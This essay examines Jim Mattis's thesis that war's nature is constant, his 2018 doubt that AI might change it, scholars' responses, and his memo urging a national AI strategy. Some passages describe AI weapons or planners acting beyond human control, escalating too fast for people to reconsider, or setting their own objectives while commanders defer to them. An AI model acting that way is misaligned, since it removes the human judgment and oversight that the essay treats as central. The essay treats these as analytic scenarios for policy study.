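# Jim Mattis on artificial intelligence, the nature of war and national strategy

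## Jim Mattis's career and his view of war before 2018

Jim Mattis (born 1950) is a retired US Marine Corps general who served as Secretary of Defense from January 20, 2017 to January 1, 2019. He is known as a serious reader of military history, and for most of his career he argued that weapons and tactics change while war itself stays fundamentally the same. In February 2018, while in office, he said that artificial intelligence had made him question that view. The significance of the remark depends on what he had believed before, which he had set out in writing in 2003 and again in 2008.

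### Career and office

Mattis earned a degree in history, joined the Marine Corps Reserve in 1969 and became an infantry officer. He commanded a battalion in the 1991 Gulf War, a task force in southern Afghanistan in late 2001, and the 1st Marine Division during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and when it returned there in 2004.

In November 2007 he took over Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that worked on doctrine, training and experiments for all the services. In that post he had to judge concepts of war built around new technology. From August 2010 to March 2013 he led Central Command, which is responsible for US operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. He then retired from the Marines and became a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, before Donald Trump chose him as secretary of defense.

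A defense secretary has a good deal of power over military AI but very little over AI in general. He can set the department's priorities, create offices, issue policies that bind the services (on autonomous weapons, for instance) and decide what to request in the defense budget, though Congress decides what money he gets. Other departments handle civilian research funding, export controls, the immigration of foreign scientists and the regulation of commercial products, and he has no general power to make a technology company work for him. A strategy that binds the whole government has to come from the president or Congress, so a defense secretary can at most argue for one.

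### The nature and the character of war

Mattis's thesis draws on a distinction, commonly taught in American military education, between the nature of war and its character. Mewett (2014), in *Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character*, gives the usual definitions. The nature of war is what separates it from other things people do, namely that it is violent, interactive (the enemy acts too) and political. Anything that lacks one of these features is not war. The character of war is the form wars take in a particular time and place, shaped by technology, law, culture and military organization.

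The vocabulary comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and left his main work, *On War*, unfinished when he died in 1831. The book defines war as "an act of violence intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will" and compares it to two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. Taken alone, that comparison implies that both sides will use all the force they have. Real wars mostly stop well short of this, partly because neither side can use all its force at once, but mainly because of politics. A government goes to war for a political aim, and how much it values that aim determines how much it will sacrifice and when it will give up. This is the reasoning behind Clausewitz's best-known formula, that war is a continuation of policy by other means.

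Clausewitz uses the word "friction" for whatever makes real war different from war on paper. He compares it to the experience of a traveler who expects two easy stages before nightfall but finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night. Such accidents multiply in an army because any individual in it can cause a delay. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Danger and exhaustion make everything worse. Commanders also know the enemy's position only from unreliable reports. Clausewitz concludes that war is the human activity most like gambling.

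Clausewitz ends his first chapter by comparing war to a chameleon, because it changes somewhat in every case. He also describes it as a "wonderful trinity" of tendencies: hatred and violence, which he likens to blind instinct; the play of chance and probability, where commanders' courage and talent have room to work; and subordination to policy, which is a matter of reason. He associates these mainly with the people, the army and the government respectively. Every war contains all three, in varying proportions. Milevski (2026) argues in *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test* that war is hard to forecast because these tendencies interact, much as a body under the pull of three or more forces can move in ways that no one can calculate. He expects the trinity to hold for as far ahead as he can see, with one arguable exception, an AI capable of doing strategy.

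Gunpowder illustrates the difference between war's nature and its character. It changed the character of war by bringing down castle walls, letting infantry kill at a distance after fairly short training, and making armies more expensive. To Clausewitz, gunpowder and the steady improvement of firearms proved that civilization had done nothing to weaken the urge to destroy the enemy. Firearms were still subject to friction, as in his example of a fog that stops a battery from firing at the right moment. Whether gunpowder also remade the state is a separate dispute. Researchers at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, had argued that gunpowder warfare helped to produce absolute monarchy. Mewett asks whether rulers who already wanted more power instead used the technology to get it.

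Clausewitz himself may not have thought the nature of war was fixed, and Echevarria (2017) argues in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* that he did not. In two documents he drafted for a group of Prussian officers in 1812 and 1813, Clausewitz wrote that the French Revolution had changed the nature of war. The Revolution had drawn the whole people into war, which made the fighting more hostile and let rulers pursue larger aims. In a chapter of *On War* that he revised between 1828 and 1830, he still described war's nature as composite and variable. On this reading, the tendencies in the trinity are permanent but vary in strength, and a large enough shift in strength amounts to a change of nature. Editors at the Army War College's War Room (2026) also suspect that the slogan about war's enduring nature and changing character came after Clausewitz.

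But the firmer version was the official doctrine of Mattis's own service. In 1989 the Marine Corps issued a short manual that its commandant told every officer to read and reread. The revised edition, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997), keeps the manual's statement that "the basic nature of war is constant" while means and methods evolve. It treats friction, uncertainty and disorder as permanent attributes of war, which commanders can reduce but never remove. It adds that no degree of technological development "will diminish the human dimension in war."

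This doctrine combines two kinds of claim. The claim that war is violent and political is true by definition, so no invention could refute it. At most, an invention could lead to a kind of conflict that should no longer be called war. The claim that war will stay human and unpredictable is about the world. It has held up so far, but a sufficiently strange technology might prove it wrong. Before 2018, Mattis mostly defended this second claim.

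### The email of November 2003

His best-known statement of the thesis is an email he wrote on November 20, 2003, between his two tours in Iraq. A colleague had asked what to tell officers who thought they were too busy to read. Marines forwarded his reply to one another until it reached Jill Russell, a military historian, who published it on a blog in 2013 with Mattis's permission. Russell (2016) is a repost of her blog post and includes the full email and her exchange with him.

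Most of the email is about books. Mattis wrote that an officer who does not read has to learn from experience, and that young men die as a result. Before the invasion of Iraq, he required his field-grade officers to read a history of the British defeat at Kut in the First World War. He himself read T. E. Lawrence, a biography of Gertrude Bell and a study of Alexander the Great. He concluded from this reading that "we face NOTHING new under the sun."

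Mattis was responding to believers in "fourth-generation warfare," a theory that war had entered a new age in which insurgents and terrorist networks wear down the political will of states. They said that the nature of war had fundamentally changed and that the tactics were wholly new. "Not really," Mattis answered. He said Alexander the Great "would not be in the least bit perplexed by the enemy" in Iraq. He argued that people had been fighting for 5,000 years and that commanders should use that experience.

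In the email, Mattis does not separate his claim about the nature of war from his claim about tactics. The claim about tactics is much harder to defend, since tactics are part of war's character, and he does not seem to have held it strictly. In the same message he warned that in the information age things can change "rather abruptly and at warp speed," and that those who fail to adapt will go the way Darwin predicts. Russell wrote to him to object that the fourth-generation theorists did study history. One of the best known, Martin van Creveld, had based his case on changes across the centuries, such as the end of the custom of letting prisoners go home on parole to collect their own ransom. These theorists distrusted the habit of defining the future by the most recent victories. Mattis replied to her the same day, narrowing his criticism to people who took an "ahistorical view of war" and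 used the theory to say that everything was new and little could be learned from the past.

An admirer made a tougher criticism in *The Mattis Book Club* (2013), a blog post for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The writer asked how anyone could know that the nature of war had not changed in 5,000 years. Many of the old accounts are unreliable. The historian Hans Delbrück found by simple arithmetic that chroniclers had got famous ancient battles badly wrong. Alexander's opponents and Iraqi militiamen may all have been humans using force to impose their will, but knowing this helps a planner very little. And a pattern that has always held may still break. This last objection, the problem of induction, seems to be the serious one for Mattis's thesis. Five thousand years of wars in which humans made the decisions are strong evidence about the next war of that kind,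 but much weaker evidence about a war in which humans don't make them.

### The 2008 guidance on effects-based operations

On August 14, 2008, as head of Joint Forces Command, Mattis told his staff in a signed directive to abandon a doctrine called effects-based operations. The directive was more carefully argued than the email, which was a hasty private note.

The doctrine grew out of air-power planning. *Effects-Based Operations* (Deptula, 2001) traced it to the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War and recommended it as a foundation for American security strategy. Deptula, an Air Force general, subtitled the essay "Change in the Nature of Warfare." Under the doctrine, planners start with the behavior they want from the enemy and work backward to the actions that should produce it. If the aim is to disable a city's air defenses, cutting the electricity may work as well as destroying every radar.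 By 2004 Joint Forces Command had extended the doctrine from targets to whole societies. Its planners were to use a procedure called system-of-systems analysis to map the enemy as a system of linked parts, choose military or other actions that would change the system's behavior, then measure the results and adjust.

In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, Mattis accepted the effects-based method for closed systems such as power grids, road networks and railways, where a planner can predict how losing one part will affect the rest and check the result afterward. An enemy leadership or a population is an open system, whose members decide for themselves how to respond. The same attack may frighten one government into surrender and harden another. With countless variables in play, Mattis wrote, "it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an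 action." He held that "no amount of technology or training" would make the reactions of such systems predictable, because the enemy has free will, which shows itself in courage, imagination and resolve.

He also thought the attempt did harm. Officers at headquarters who believe in prediction want ever more information, so staffs grow, decisions move upward, and subordinates receive orders in jargon they cannot follow. His remedy was the mission-type order, in which the commander states the purpose and leaves the method to people on the spot, who can respond to what no one foresaw. He had reasoned the same way five years earlier, in a 2003 press interview reposted by Alumni Sandstorm, an alumni newsletter. He described a hurricane that had left people at his base unable to send a message across the street, and asked what would happen to such networks in combat if an enemy hid a cheap jammer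 in roadside trash.

Mattis's main evidence was Israel's war against Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. Advocates of the doctrine in the Israeli forces had come to believe that precise air strikes on critical systems could immobilize an enemy, with little or no need for ground troops, and postwar studies counted this belief among the main causes of Israel's poor performance. He also cited the American air campaigns of 1991, Kosovo in 1999 and the opening days of the 2003 Iraq war, none of which, in his view, had been decisive without ground forces. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Mattis himself granted that Israel's failure had several causes, and airmen interpreted 1991 differently. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, they credited the bombing of Iraq's army with saving the lives of thousands of American soldiers and marines. They also held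 that effects-based planning might have prevented the debacle after the 2003 invasion by making commanders state at the outset what outcome they wanted and what it would take.

The guidance draws somewhat loosely on Clausewitz. Mattis credited him with a "trinity of chance, uncertainty, and friction," a phrase he took from a 2004 article by Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen; the trinity in *On War* is hostility, chance and policy. Mattis was closer to Clausewitz in denying that war was an "algebraic approach to measuring effects." Clausewitz had ridiculed the notion that civilized governments might some day do without masses of fighting men and settle matters by "a kind of algebraic action."

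His order took effect at once and barred Joint Forces Command from using, sponsoring or exporting the doctrine's terms. He kept some of its parts, including the analysis of key points in targeting and regular assessment of progress. *Maligned and misunderstood*, a defense of the doctrine in *Armed Forces Journal*, replied that the original principles had never required perfect intelligence or stifled initiative, and that Mattis was describing a later corruption of them. By 2013, the Air Force was again preparing to endorse an effects-based approach in its own doctrine, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. Mattis may well have been unfair to the doctrine's founders. But the *Armed Forces Journal* argument that they never promised so much foresight does not refute his claim that no one can have it against a human enemy.

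## Whether AI could change the nature of war

Mattis first voiced his doubt about AI on February 17, 2018, while taking reporters' questions on a flight back to Washington from Europe. One reporter recalled his view that war has an essentially human nature but a changing character, and asked whether AI would make that nature less human. According to the official transcript, the Department of Defense's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.*, Mattis called it a great question and thought aloud for a few hundred words without reaching an answer.

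According to the transcript, Mattis was questioning his "original premise that the fundamental nature of war will not change," and added, "I just don't have the answers yet." Aaron Mehta of *Defense News* corrected the grammar when quoting him and cut a few words from the end of a sentence. AFP's *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018), which called the reply an "impromptu seminar," dropped the "yet." Without that word, Mattis sounds more resigned than he was, since he had just said that the Pentagon had initiatives under way on the question and that a board of outside technologists was advising him.

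Other officials had already raised the same doubt. Robert Work, then Mattis's deputy, told an AI conference in 2017 that he was starting to believe "very, very deeply" that AI would change the nature of war. The quotation appears in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (Hoffman), an article in the winter 2017–18 issue of the Army War College's journal. By 2019, a national commission on AI co-chaired by Work had invited essays on how AI would change war's nature, and *AI Will Change War, But Not in the Way You Think* (Clifford, 2019) was written in response.

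### The steps of the argument

Put in order, Mattis's answer runs as follows.

1. War is by nature a mixture of equipment, technology, courage, competence, fear and cowardice, and the mixture is "fundamentally unpredictable."
2. Drones do not alter this. People fly them, look over the pilot's shoulder, study the video and decide whether to load bombs or cameras.
3. AI is "fundamentally different," because the machines learn and adapt quickly and are "somewhat just released."
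4. Even so, some human will act at some point, if only to "open the garage door and let them out."
5. If war ever ran "completely on automatic pilot" with everyone a spectator, it would no longer serve a political purpose, because conflict is a social problem that needs human solutions.

Mattis drew the distinction between war's nature and its character more loosely than textbooks do. He included technology in war's nature, while the usual account assigns it to war's character. If technology is part of war's nature, a new technology could change that nature. He also cited Clausewitz's comparison of war to a chameleon to illustrate war's changing character, but Hoffman points out that in one German edition the chameleon changes its *nature* somewhat in each case.

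The last two steps lead to different outcomes, but both are consistent with the old premise that the nature of war doesn't change. If a human always opens the garage door, war stays a human activity and AI doesn't change its nature. If fighting became fully automatic, it would have no political purpose, and since war is political by definition, it would no longer be war. It is therefore odd that Mattis ended by doubting the premise. His doubt makes more sense if it was about the wide range of cases in between, where governments still start wars for political reasons but machines do most of the fighting and much of the deciding. Such wars would be violent and political, but there might be very little courage or fear on the side that had the machines. Mattis seems to have had something like this in mind when he asked whether AI would remove "some of the fundamental nature of war issues."

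The step about spectators also has a gap, because people can start a fight for a political reason even if they can only watch it afterwards. Nobody on the ground steers an artillery shell after firing it, yet shelling serves policy as much as an infantry attack does. The political purpose would disappear only if the automatic pilot took over deciding whether to fight, what for and when to stop. Mattis did not say whether he meant that or only the automation of combat.

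### A remotely piloted drone

Mattis was probably right that drones do not change the nature of war, but his reason was incomplete. He argued that a drone involves more people than a crewed aircraft. But his own definition of war's nature includes courage and fear, and a drone crew far from the front needs little courage and has little to fear. War with drones keeps its nature mainly because the people under attack are afraid and fight back, and because governments send the drones for their own purposes.

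The war in Ukraine is evidence that using drones on a large scale does not remove the need for people. Michael Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a British estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and a Ukrainian plan to build a million in 2024. Russia claimed to be training thousands of drone operators but still struggled to conscript enough soldiers. The war is weaker evidence about AI, because humans were still flying most of the drones. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025) reports that both armies used AI to help find targets and steer drones, but that human pilots remained in charge as of November 2025 because AI becomes unreliable when the battlefield differs from the data it learned from.

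### A weapon that picks its own targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Simple ones have existed for a long time. Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, cites the landmine, and Hoffman cites a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on sound. The US Navy has a ship-mounted gun that can fire on incoming threats by itself, and the Army's Patriot air-defense system can do the same with missiles. Boyd and colleagues note that these systems contain no AI in the modern sense and caused no worldwide alarm over several decades, even after catastrophic mistakes. It would be strange to say that landmines changed the nature of war, so a weapon's ability to choose its target can't be enough to change it.

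Mattis emphasized learning. A landmine's behavior is fixed, but a weapon that learns may do something its owner never intended. Alloui-Cros describes a trade-off between rigid and flexible systems. An enemy who works out the rules of a rigid system can predict and exploit it, but a more flexible system makes more mistakes and is harder to control. Hoffman expects less friction from tired and frightened soldiers and more from faulty algorithms and machines that learn the wrong thing. If he is right, war with these weapons will be as unpredictable as Mattis believed, though partly for new reasons.

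The human role does shrink, however. Opening the garage door is a very low standard for human involvement, because the person who opens it may have no idea who will die. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal autonomous systems, and Boyd and colleagues ask whether someone must exercise that judgment continuously, only at the moment of a strike, or perhaps only when the factory builds the machine. The show notes for an Angry Planet podcast interview with the scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen include the line "Targeting things is a command decision." If that is right, a weapon that picks its own targets has taken over part of the commander's job, even if a person opened the door.

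### Two autonomous fleets

Two governments might each send an uncrewed fleet to seize the same strait, with neither able to recall its ships. Everyone would then be a spectator, which is close to what Mattis imagined. But both governments would still have a political purpose, and the battle would clearly be part of a war.

The governments have lost the ability to change their minds as losses mount. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a military AI should act on what its owners wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want in future. The two fleets can act only on the orders they had when they left port. It seems best to understand Mattis's worry about automatic pilot as a concern that war would still have a purpose but nobody could adjust it.

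The battle also seems unlikely to settle anything. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, imagines two perfectly rational machine commanders who calculate the likely result and then destroy their own forces accordingly. A human government that had lost its robot ships but still had an army might refuse to hand over the strait. *Ghost in the Machine* argues that killing people will remain the objective even in wars between machines, because human suffering does most to break political will. On that view, the battle between the fleets would begin a fairly ordinary war.

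Ferguson had gone further in an earlier article, *The Digital Maginot Line* (2019). He argues that machines without human agency cannot be strategically decisive, because wars have human ends and someone has to build a political order afterward. He observes that Alexander the Great conquered Asia more by winning people over than by winning battles. His argument is good support for Mattis's claim that conflict needs human solutions. It does not show that automated fighting lacks a political purpose, because a war can be fought for political aims without achieving them.

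Mattis's fifth step does hold if nobody sent the fleets. Payne warns that automatic responses to fast-moving threats could start hostilities by accident, much as trading algorithms have caused drastic swings in financial markets. Compagnoni calls violence by an AI with no freely chosen purpose "an unnatural disaster" rather than war. He adds that if AIs ever formed societies with their own aims, they could fight their own wars, which would differ in nature from human ones.

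Compagnoni thinks human war could change if an AI far more capable than any person took part. Chance would matter less to a commander who could foresee nearly everything, and policy would matter less once the fighting moved too fast for political leaders to control. But he acknowledges that small errors in a model of a complex system grow quickly, making perfect foresight impossible, which weakens his argument about chance. And if both sides had such an AI, each AI would have to predict an opponent as capable as itself.

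### A commander who always agrees

The hardest case for Mattis is a war in which people are involved at every stage, with soldiers fighting, pilots flying and a general signing each order, but an AI draws up the plans and the general has never rejected one.

Parts of this already exist. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) studies COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action for military planners, and warns against relying too much on its numerical measures. Boyd and colleagues report that Israeli forces in Gaza used AI to identify and locate Hamas leaders and command centers. They think using AI in war makes human oversight difficult in some cases and impossible in others, but this is a general judgment, and they give no figures on how often officers rejected the software's proposals.

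Alloui-Cros argues that AI leaves war's nature intact as long as humans stay in control and are free to reject its advice. The general in this example is free to reject the advice but never does. I think the test should be whether the general would refuse a bad plan if the AI proposed one.

Generals who approve an AI's plans remain in command only if they can follow the reasoning and check that each plan is sound. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that commanders could become the agents of an AI's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies." Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* calls the slide into letting the machine lead "minotaur drift" and attributes it to automation bias, the human tendency to defer to a computer's output. A better model may make this worse by giving generals less reason to check. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) therefore wants armed forces to consider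 how well people and machines work together, as well as how reliable the model is.

If the measure is the number of people involved, as it is for Mattis, this war is as human as any in history. But if human judgment is what makes war human, this war may be less human than the battle of the two fleets, because the governments in that battle at least chose their own aims.

### Replies from strategists

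Few writers on this question were responding to Mattis. One who was, in Small Wars Journal, quotes his remark about automatic pilot and concludes that war's nature "would definitively change" if autonomous technologies became the default. Mattis's words only partly support this conclusion, because fighting with no political purpose could equally count as something other than war. Payne, Alloui-Cros, Compagnoni and Hoffman discuss the same question without mentioning him, though Hoffman's article came out at about the time Mattis spoke.

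Hoffman argues that AI will change war's nature by degrees. He expects it to affect all three elements of Clausewitz's trinity of hostility, chance and policy. Automated propaganda could inflame or subdue a population, and citizens may care less about a war that robots fight for them. Software could supply some of the intuition that commanders used to get from experience. Very fast attacks would force governments to delegate decisions in advance. He still expects war to remain politically directed violence, full of friction. He kept this view after generative AI arrived. In *AI's impact on war's enduring nature* (2023), he and D'Amelio find that AI will affect war's nature but not substantially alter it.

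Almost nothing could disprove this position. If hostility, chance and policy can each grow or shrink a great deal without this counting as a change in the nature of war, the claim that war's nature endures means little. Hoffman himself asks whether requiring one of the three to disappear altogether sets the standard too high. By a lower standard, Mattis was right to doubt his premise, but AI would not be the first thing to change war's nature, since Clausewitz thought the French Revolution had done so.

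Payne sees a sharper break, because an AI need not share human psychology. People value what they hold above what they might gain, for instance, which favors the defender. Payne expects AI to favor attack, partly because it lacks this bias. An AI might also escalate to meet a standard of credibility set beforehand, too fast for anyone to reconsider. Payne thinks nuclear strategy, by contrast, still depended on frightened people guessing at one another's intentions. In the Cuban missile crisis, leaders felt their way forward in confusion and acted little like the rational players of game theory. Payne therefore disagrees with the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, who apparently said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete.

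Payne's argument is the most direct case that AI could change what Mattis thought permanent. It relies on machines reasoning very differently from people. Alloui-Cros objects that humans design these systems and build in their own view of the problem, so the systems take on human biases too. Payne's argument is also a forecast, and he admits it is speculative, according to an NDU Press review (2019) of his 2018 book.

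Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use economics to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Machine learning makes prediction easier to get, and when one input becomes easier to get, the things people use with it become more valuable. For prediction, those are good data and clear judgment. In The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, they give the example of an AI that can forecast rain, while a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. They expect AI to make people more important in war because good data is scarce there and disputes about aims are common.

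The argument works well for software that only predicts, but less well for the AI agents that Boyd and colleagues describe. These agents could take a broad order, such as establishing air superiority, break it into tasks and direct many other systems to carry them out. A person would still choose the goal, but the agent would make many of the smaller judgments along the way. The example of the general who always agrees also shows that armies will not necessarily use human judgment just because it has become more valuable.

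Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that AI is incapable of military command. Machine learning works by induction, generalizing from past examples. They say command needs abduction, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete and surprising evidence, such as why an enemy has suddenly gone quiet. In their view, no amount of data or computing power will turn induction into abduction. They discount AI's success at board games because war, unlike a board game, has no fixed rules.

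Hunter and Bowen's confidence about the limits of the technology has held up poorly. They wrote that general AI existed only in science fiction and that no known research program could lead to it. Two years later, Boyd and colleagues described language models that seemed to reason in advanced, humanlike ways and had apparently brought machine-made military decisions within reach. But even if Hunter and Bowen are right that an AI would command badly, armies might let it command anyway. Mattis's premise would then be in doubt because people had stopped exercising their own judgment, even if the machine's judgment was poor.

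## The call for a national AI strategy, and what Mattis wrote about AI

Four weeks before Mattis told reporters that AI had made him doubt his view of war, he issued a strategy that kept to the orthodox view. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) predicts that new commercial technology "will change society and, ultimately, the character of war." This is a safe prediction by the usual definitions, since technology has always changed war's character. The strategy also explains why the department wanted AI and describes a competition with China that the Pentagon could not conduct alone. Mattis reportedly took the problem of that competition to the president in May 2018.

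### The National Defense Strategy of January 2018

Mattis announced the strategy on January 19, 2018, in a speech at a Johns Hopkins University school in Washington, according to Garamone's *DoD Official* (2018). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Distinguished Voices Series with Jim Mattis*, a public interview from September 2019, he recalled asking for the current strategy on his first working day. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told him there wasn't one, and that night he started writing on a yellow pad. He didn't mention that Congress had already required the secretary to produce such a strategy in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Any secretary would have had to write one, so the choice of priorities is better evidence about Mattis than the fact that he produced a strategy.

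He made competition with China and Russia the department's main concern, ahead of terrorism. The strategy presents AI as part of the reason America's lead was shrinking. For decades American forces could go where they wanted and operate how they wanted, but rivals could now contest them on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Much of the important new technology also came from commercial firms, so competitors and even terrorists could get it. The strategy's list includes AI, autonomy, robotics, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and biotechnology.

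The proposed remedy was for the Pentagon to adopt commercial breakthroughs faster. The Pentagon promised to "invest broadly in military application of autonomy, artificial intelligence, and machine learning." This was one of eight areas for modernization, and its single-sentence entry does not specify funding, a responsible office or a deadline. The full strategy is classified and may include more detail. But AI does not seem to have been at the center of Mattis's thinking about technology. When the Council's president asked him in 2019 about America's eroding technological edge, he named 5G networks, hypersonic weapons and the militarization of space as areas the department had looked at, but did not mention AI.

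The White House had singled out AI in its December 2017 National Security Strategy, before Mattis took up the subject. C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018) reported that the administration's plans for advancing the technology remained unclear.

The strategy got a fairly good reception. Evans, Eaglen and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, praised its clear priorities, though several doubted that the country would pay for it. Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, complained that the strategy's only discernible theory of victory was restoring America's lost advantages. The same complaint applies to the sentence on AI, which promises investment without naming a military problem for AI to solve. Yet Blank (2020), in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*, quotes Mattis telling a Stanford class that every military that modernized successfully had first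 defined the specific problem it was trying to solve.

Dennis Blasko, a former Army officer who studies China's armed forces, pointed out in the same roundtable that the president and the Pentagon disagreed about China. Trump had spoken of building "a great partnership" with China and other rivals, while the Pentagon said China meant to displace the United States as the leading world power.

The strategy says China has an "all-of-nation long-term strategy" and concludes that the United States must likewise combine diplomacy, economics, finance, intelligence and military force. For most of these, Mattis could only offer to help the Departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and others.

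### The memo of May 2018

*The New York Times* reported on August 26, 2018 that Mattis had sent Trump a memo in May urging him to create a national AI strategy. Nobody appears to have published the memo, and McWillie, in *Is machine learning the future of national security*, calls it "still unreleased." MeriTalk, VentureBeat and Edwards (2018), in *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy*, all base their accounts on the *Times* report, so they do not independently confirm it.

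By these accounts, Mattis told the president that the United States was not keeping pace with China. He proposed a presidential commission that could inspire a "whole of country effort" and put the United States ahead in defense and in a wider "transformation of the human condition." VentureBeat prints "a whole country effort" instead, which barely changes the meaning but shows that anyone quoting the memo is relying on secondhand versions.

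China had published its plan in July 2017, aiming to lead the world in AI by 2030. VentureBeat describes Mattis as asking for a strategy "akin to" China's, which may be the reporter's comparison and not his. The United States would have had difficulty copying that plan closely, because it relied partly on "military-civil fusion," in which companies such as Baidu and Tencent work with the armed forces. An American president has much less power over technology companies, and in 2018 thousands of Google employees were objecting to their company's work for the Pentagon. An American "whole of country effort" would have depended mostly on persuasion and money. None of the accounts reports how much Mattis thought the government should spend, or which departments should do what.

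### What Mattis took from Kissinger

The phrase about the human condition and the idea of a commission both come from Henry Kissinger, national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his essay for *The Atlantic*, proposed "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision." Kissinger's own list of his articles dates the essay June 1, 2018, which is presumably the date of the magazine issue, since Mattis was already quoting the essay in May.

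Kissinger became interested in AI at a conference three years earlier. He was about to skip a session on it when the speaker began describing a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program, AlphaGo, went on to beat the world's best players. Kissinger wondered how such machines would affect history. He worried that they would misinterpret human instructions because they lack context, as when Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, began producing racist remarks. He also thought that relying on AI could change how people think, and that machines might reach conclusions they could not explain, leaving societies unable to interpret the world they lived in. He compared this possible fate to that of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

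Kissinger wrote that ordinary automation deals with means, while AI "establishes its own objectives." If that were true of military AI, a war run by machines could lose its human political purpose, as Mattis had suggested in February. But Kissinger's main example, AlphaGo, does not support the claim. Although AlphaGo found moves that no human had thought of, its designers had chosen its objective, which was to win at Go. Kissinger says as much later in the essay, where he writes that AI playing Go has only one purpose. His example shows that AI can find surprising means, which an army can use while still fighting for its government's aims.

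Kissinger complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses for security and intelligence than its effect on people, so it is a little surprising that a defense secretary took up his essay. Mattis seems to have accepted part of the complaint, since he asked for something beyond defense, but he changed the purpose. Kissinger wanted the commission above all to relate AI to "humanistic traditions," and he treated the transformation of the human condition as something to understand before it was too late. In his memo, Mattis treated it as something in which the United States should be a leader.

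The two aims are partly compatible. Kissinger also noted that other countries had made AI a major national project and that the United States had not. A country that leads in AI may also have more say in how people use it. But the two aims would probably have led to different commissions. A commission on competition with China would need people who know about chips, research budgets and procurement, and would want to move fast. Kissinger's would need philosophers and historians, and might well conclude that some uses of AI should wait. The published fragments of the memo don't show which kind of commission Mattis had in mind.

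### What the government did

On May 10, 2018, the White House announced the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a body within the National Science and Technology Council that was to help coordinate federal research. MeriTalk places Mattis's memo shortly after this announcement and VentureBeat places it weeks after, so he probably wrote it in the second half of May, and it cannot have prompted the committee. He may have thought the committee too narrow, since coordinating research is a much smaller job than developing a national vision, but none of the accounts gives his opinion of it.

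In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defense authorization act. This looks more like what Mattis had asked for. It brought in outsiders, and Robert Work, his former deputy, helped to lead it. But it was a congressional commission rather than a presidential one, and its subject was national security and defense, which Kissinger thought governments already favored. Representative Elise Stefanik had also introduced a bill for such a commission in March 2018, about two months before Mattis's memo. His support could have helped the proposal, but there is no evidence that it did.

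Trump signed an executive order on AI on February 11, 2019, six weeks after Mattis left office. Nurkin and Rodriguez (2019) call the order "useful, but vague" in *A Candle in the Dark*, a strategy paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The order set out principles and priorities for AI development across the government, and they valued it mainly for adding some urgency. It did not name China, which was central to the memo as reported. The order is closer to a national strategy from the president than the committee or the commission is. The only evidence that connects the order to the memo is that it came later, and this evidence is weak because China's plan and pressure from industry gave the White House other reasons to act.

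Nurkin and Rodriguez wrote later in 2019 that, even after the order, the United States still had no formal AI strategy for the whole government, although sixteen other countries had published national strategies of some kind. Some of those were little more than statements of ambition, so the count somewhat exaggerates how far behind the United States was. In October 2024, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, presented a new presidential memorandum as the nation's "first-ever strategy" for using AI and managing its risks in national security (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). Sullivan had an obvious interest in calling it the first, but even his description covers only national security, and Mattis had reportedly asked for a broader strategy six years earlier.

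### His remarks after leaving office

Mattis discussed AI at least twice after he left the Pentagon. In December 2020, he told the Stanford class that AI and other new technologies were "double edged swords" and that he expected many robots on future battlefields. He also expected some units to send messages by motorcycle, because a cyberattack can't cut off a motorcycle. He had raised much the same concern in 2003 about a cheap jammer hidden in roadside trash.

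His main example in that class was the tank. The British invented it, and by 1939 the French had the best ones. The Germans had worse tanks but put radios in them, connected them to dive bombers and trained their crews to use initiative, and in 1940 they won. Mattis concluded that the advantage goes to whoever integrates a technology best. If AI is like the tank, this weakens the case for a national strategy that is mainly about leading in research. A country could have the best AI models and still lose to an army that had trained its officers to use slightly worse ones. A national strategy could help with this only if it changed how the armed forces adopt technology, which is largely the Pentagon's job.

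On January 28, 2021 (Small Wars Journal, *Leadership & Strategy*, 2021), Mattis discussed the nature of war again in a conversation with Michael Vickers, a former under secretary of defense for intelligence. Pincus's *General James Mattis and the Changing Nature of War* reports that Mattis again described fear, courage, skill and mistakes as part of it. He then asked what would happen if robots and autonomous systems removed the fear, and how anyone would stop such a war.

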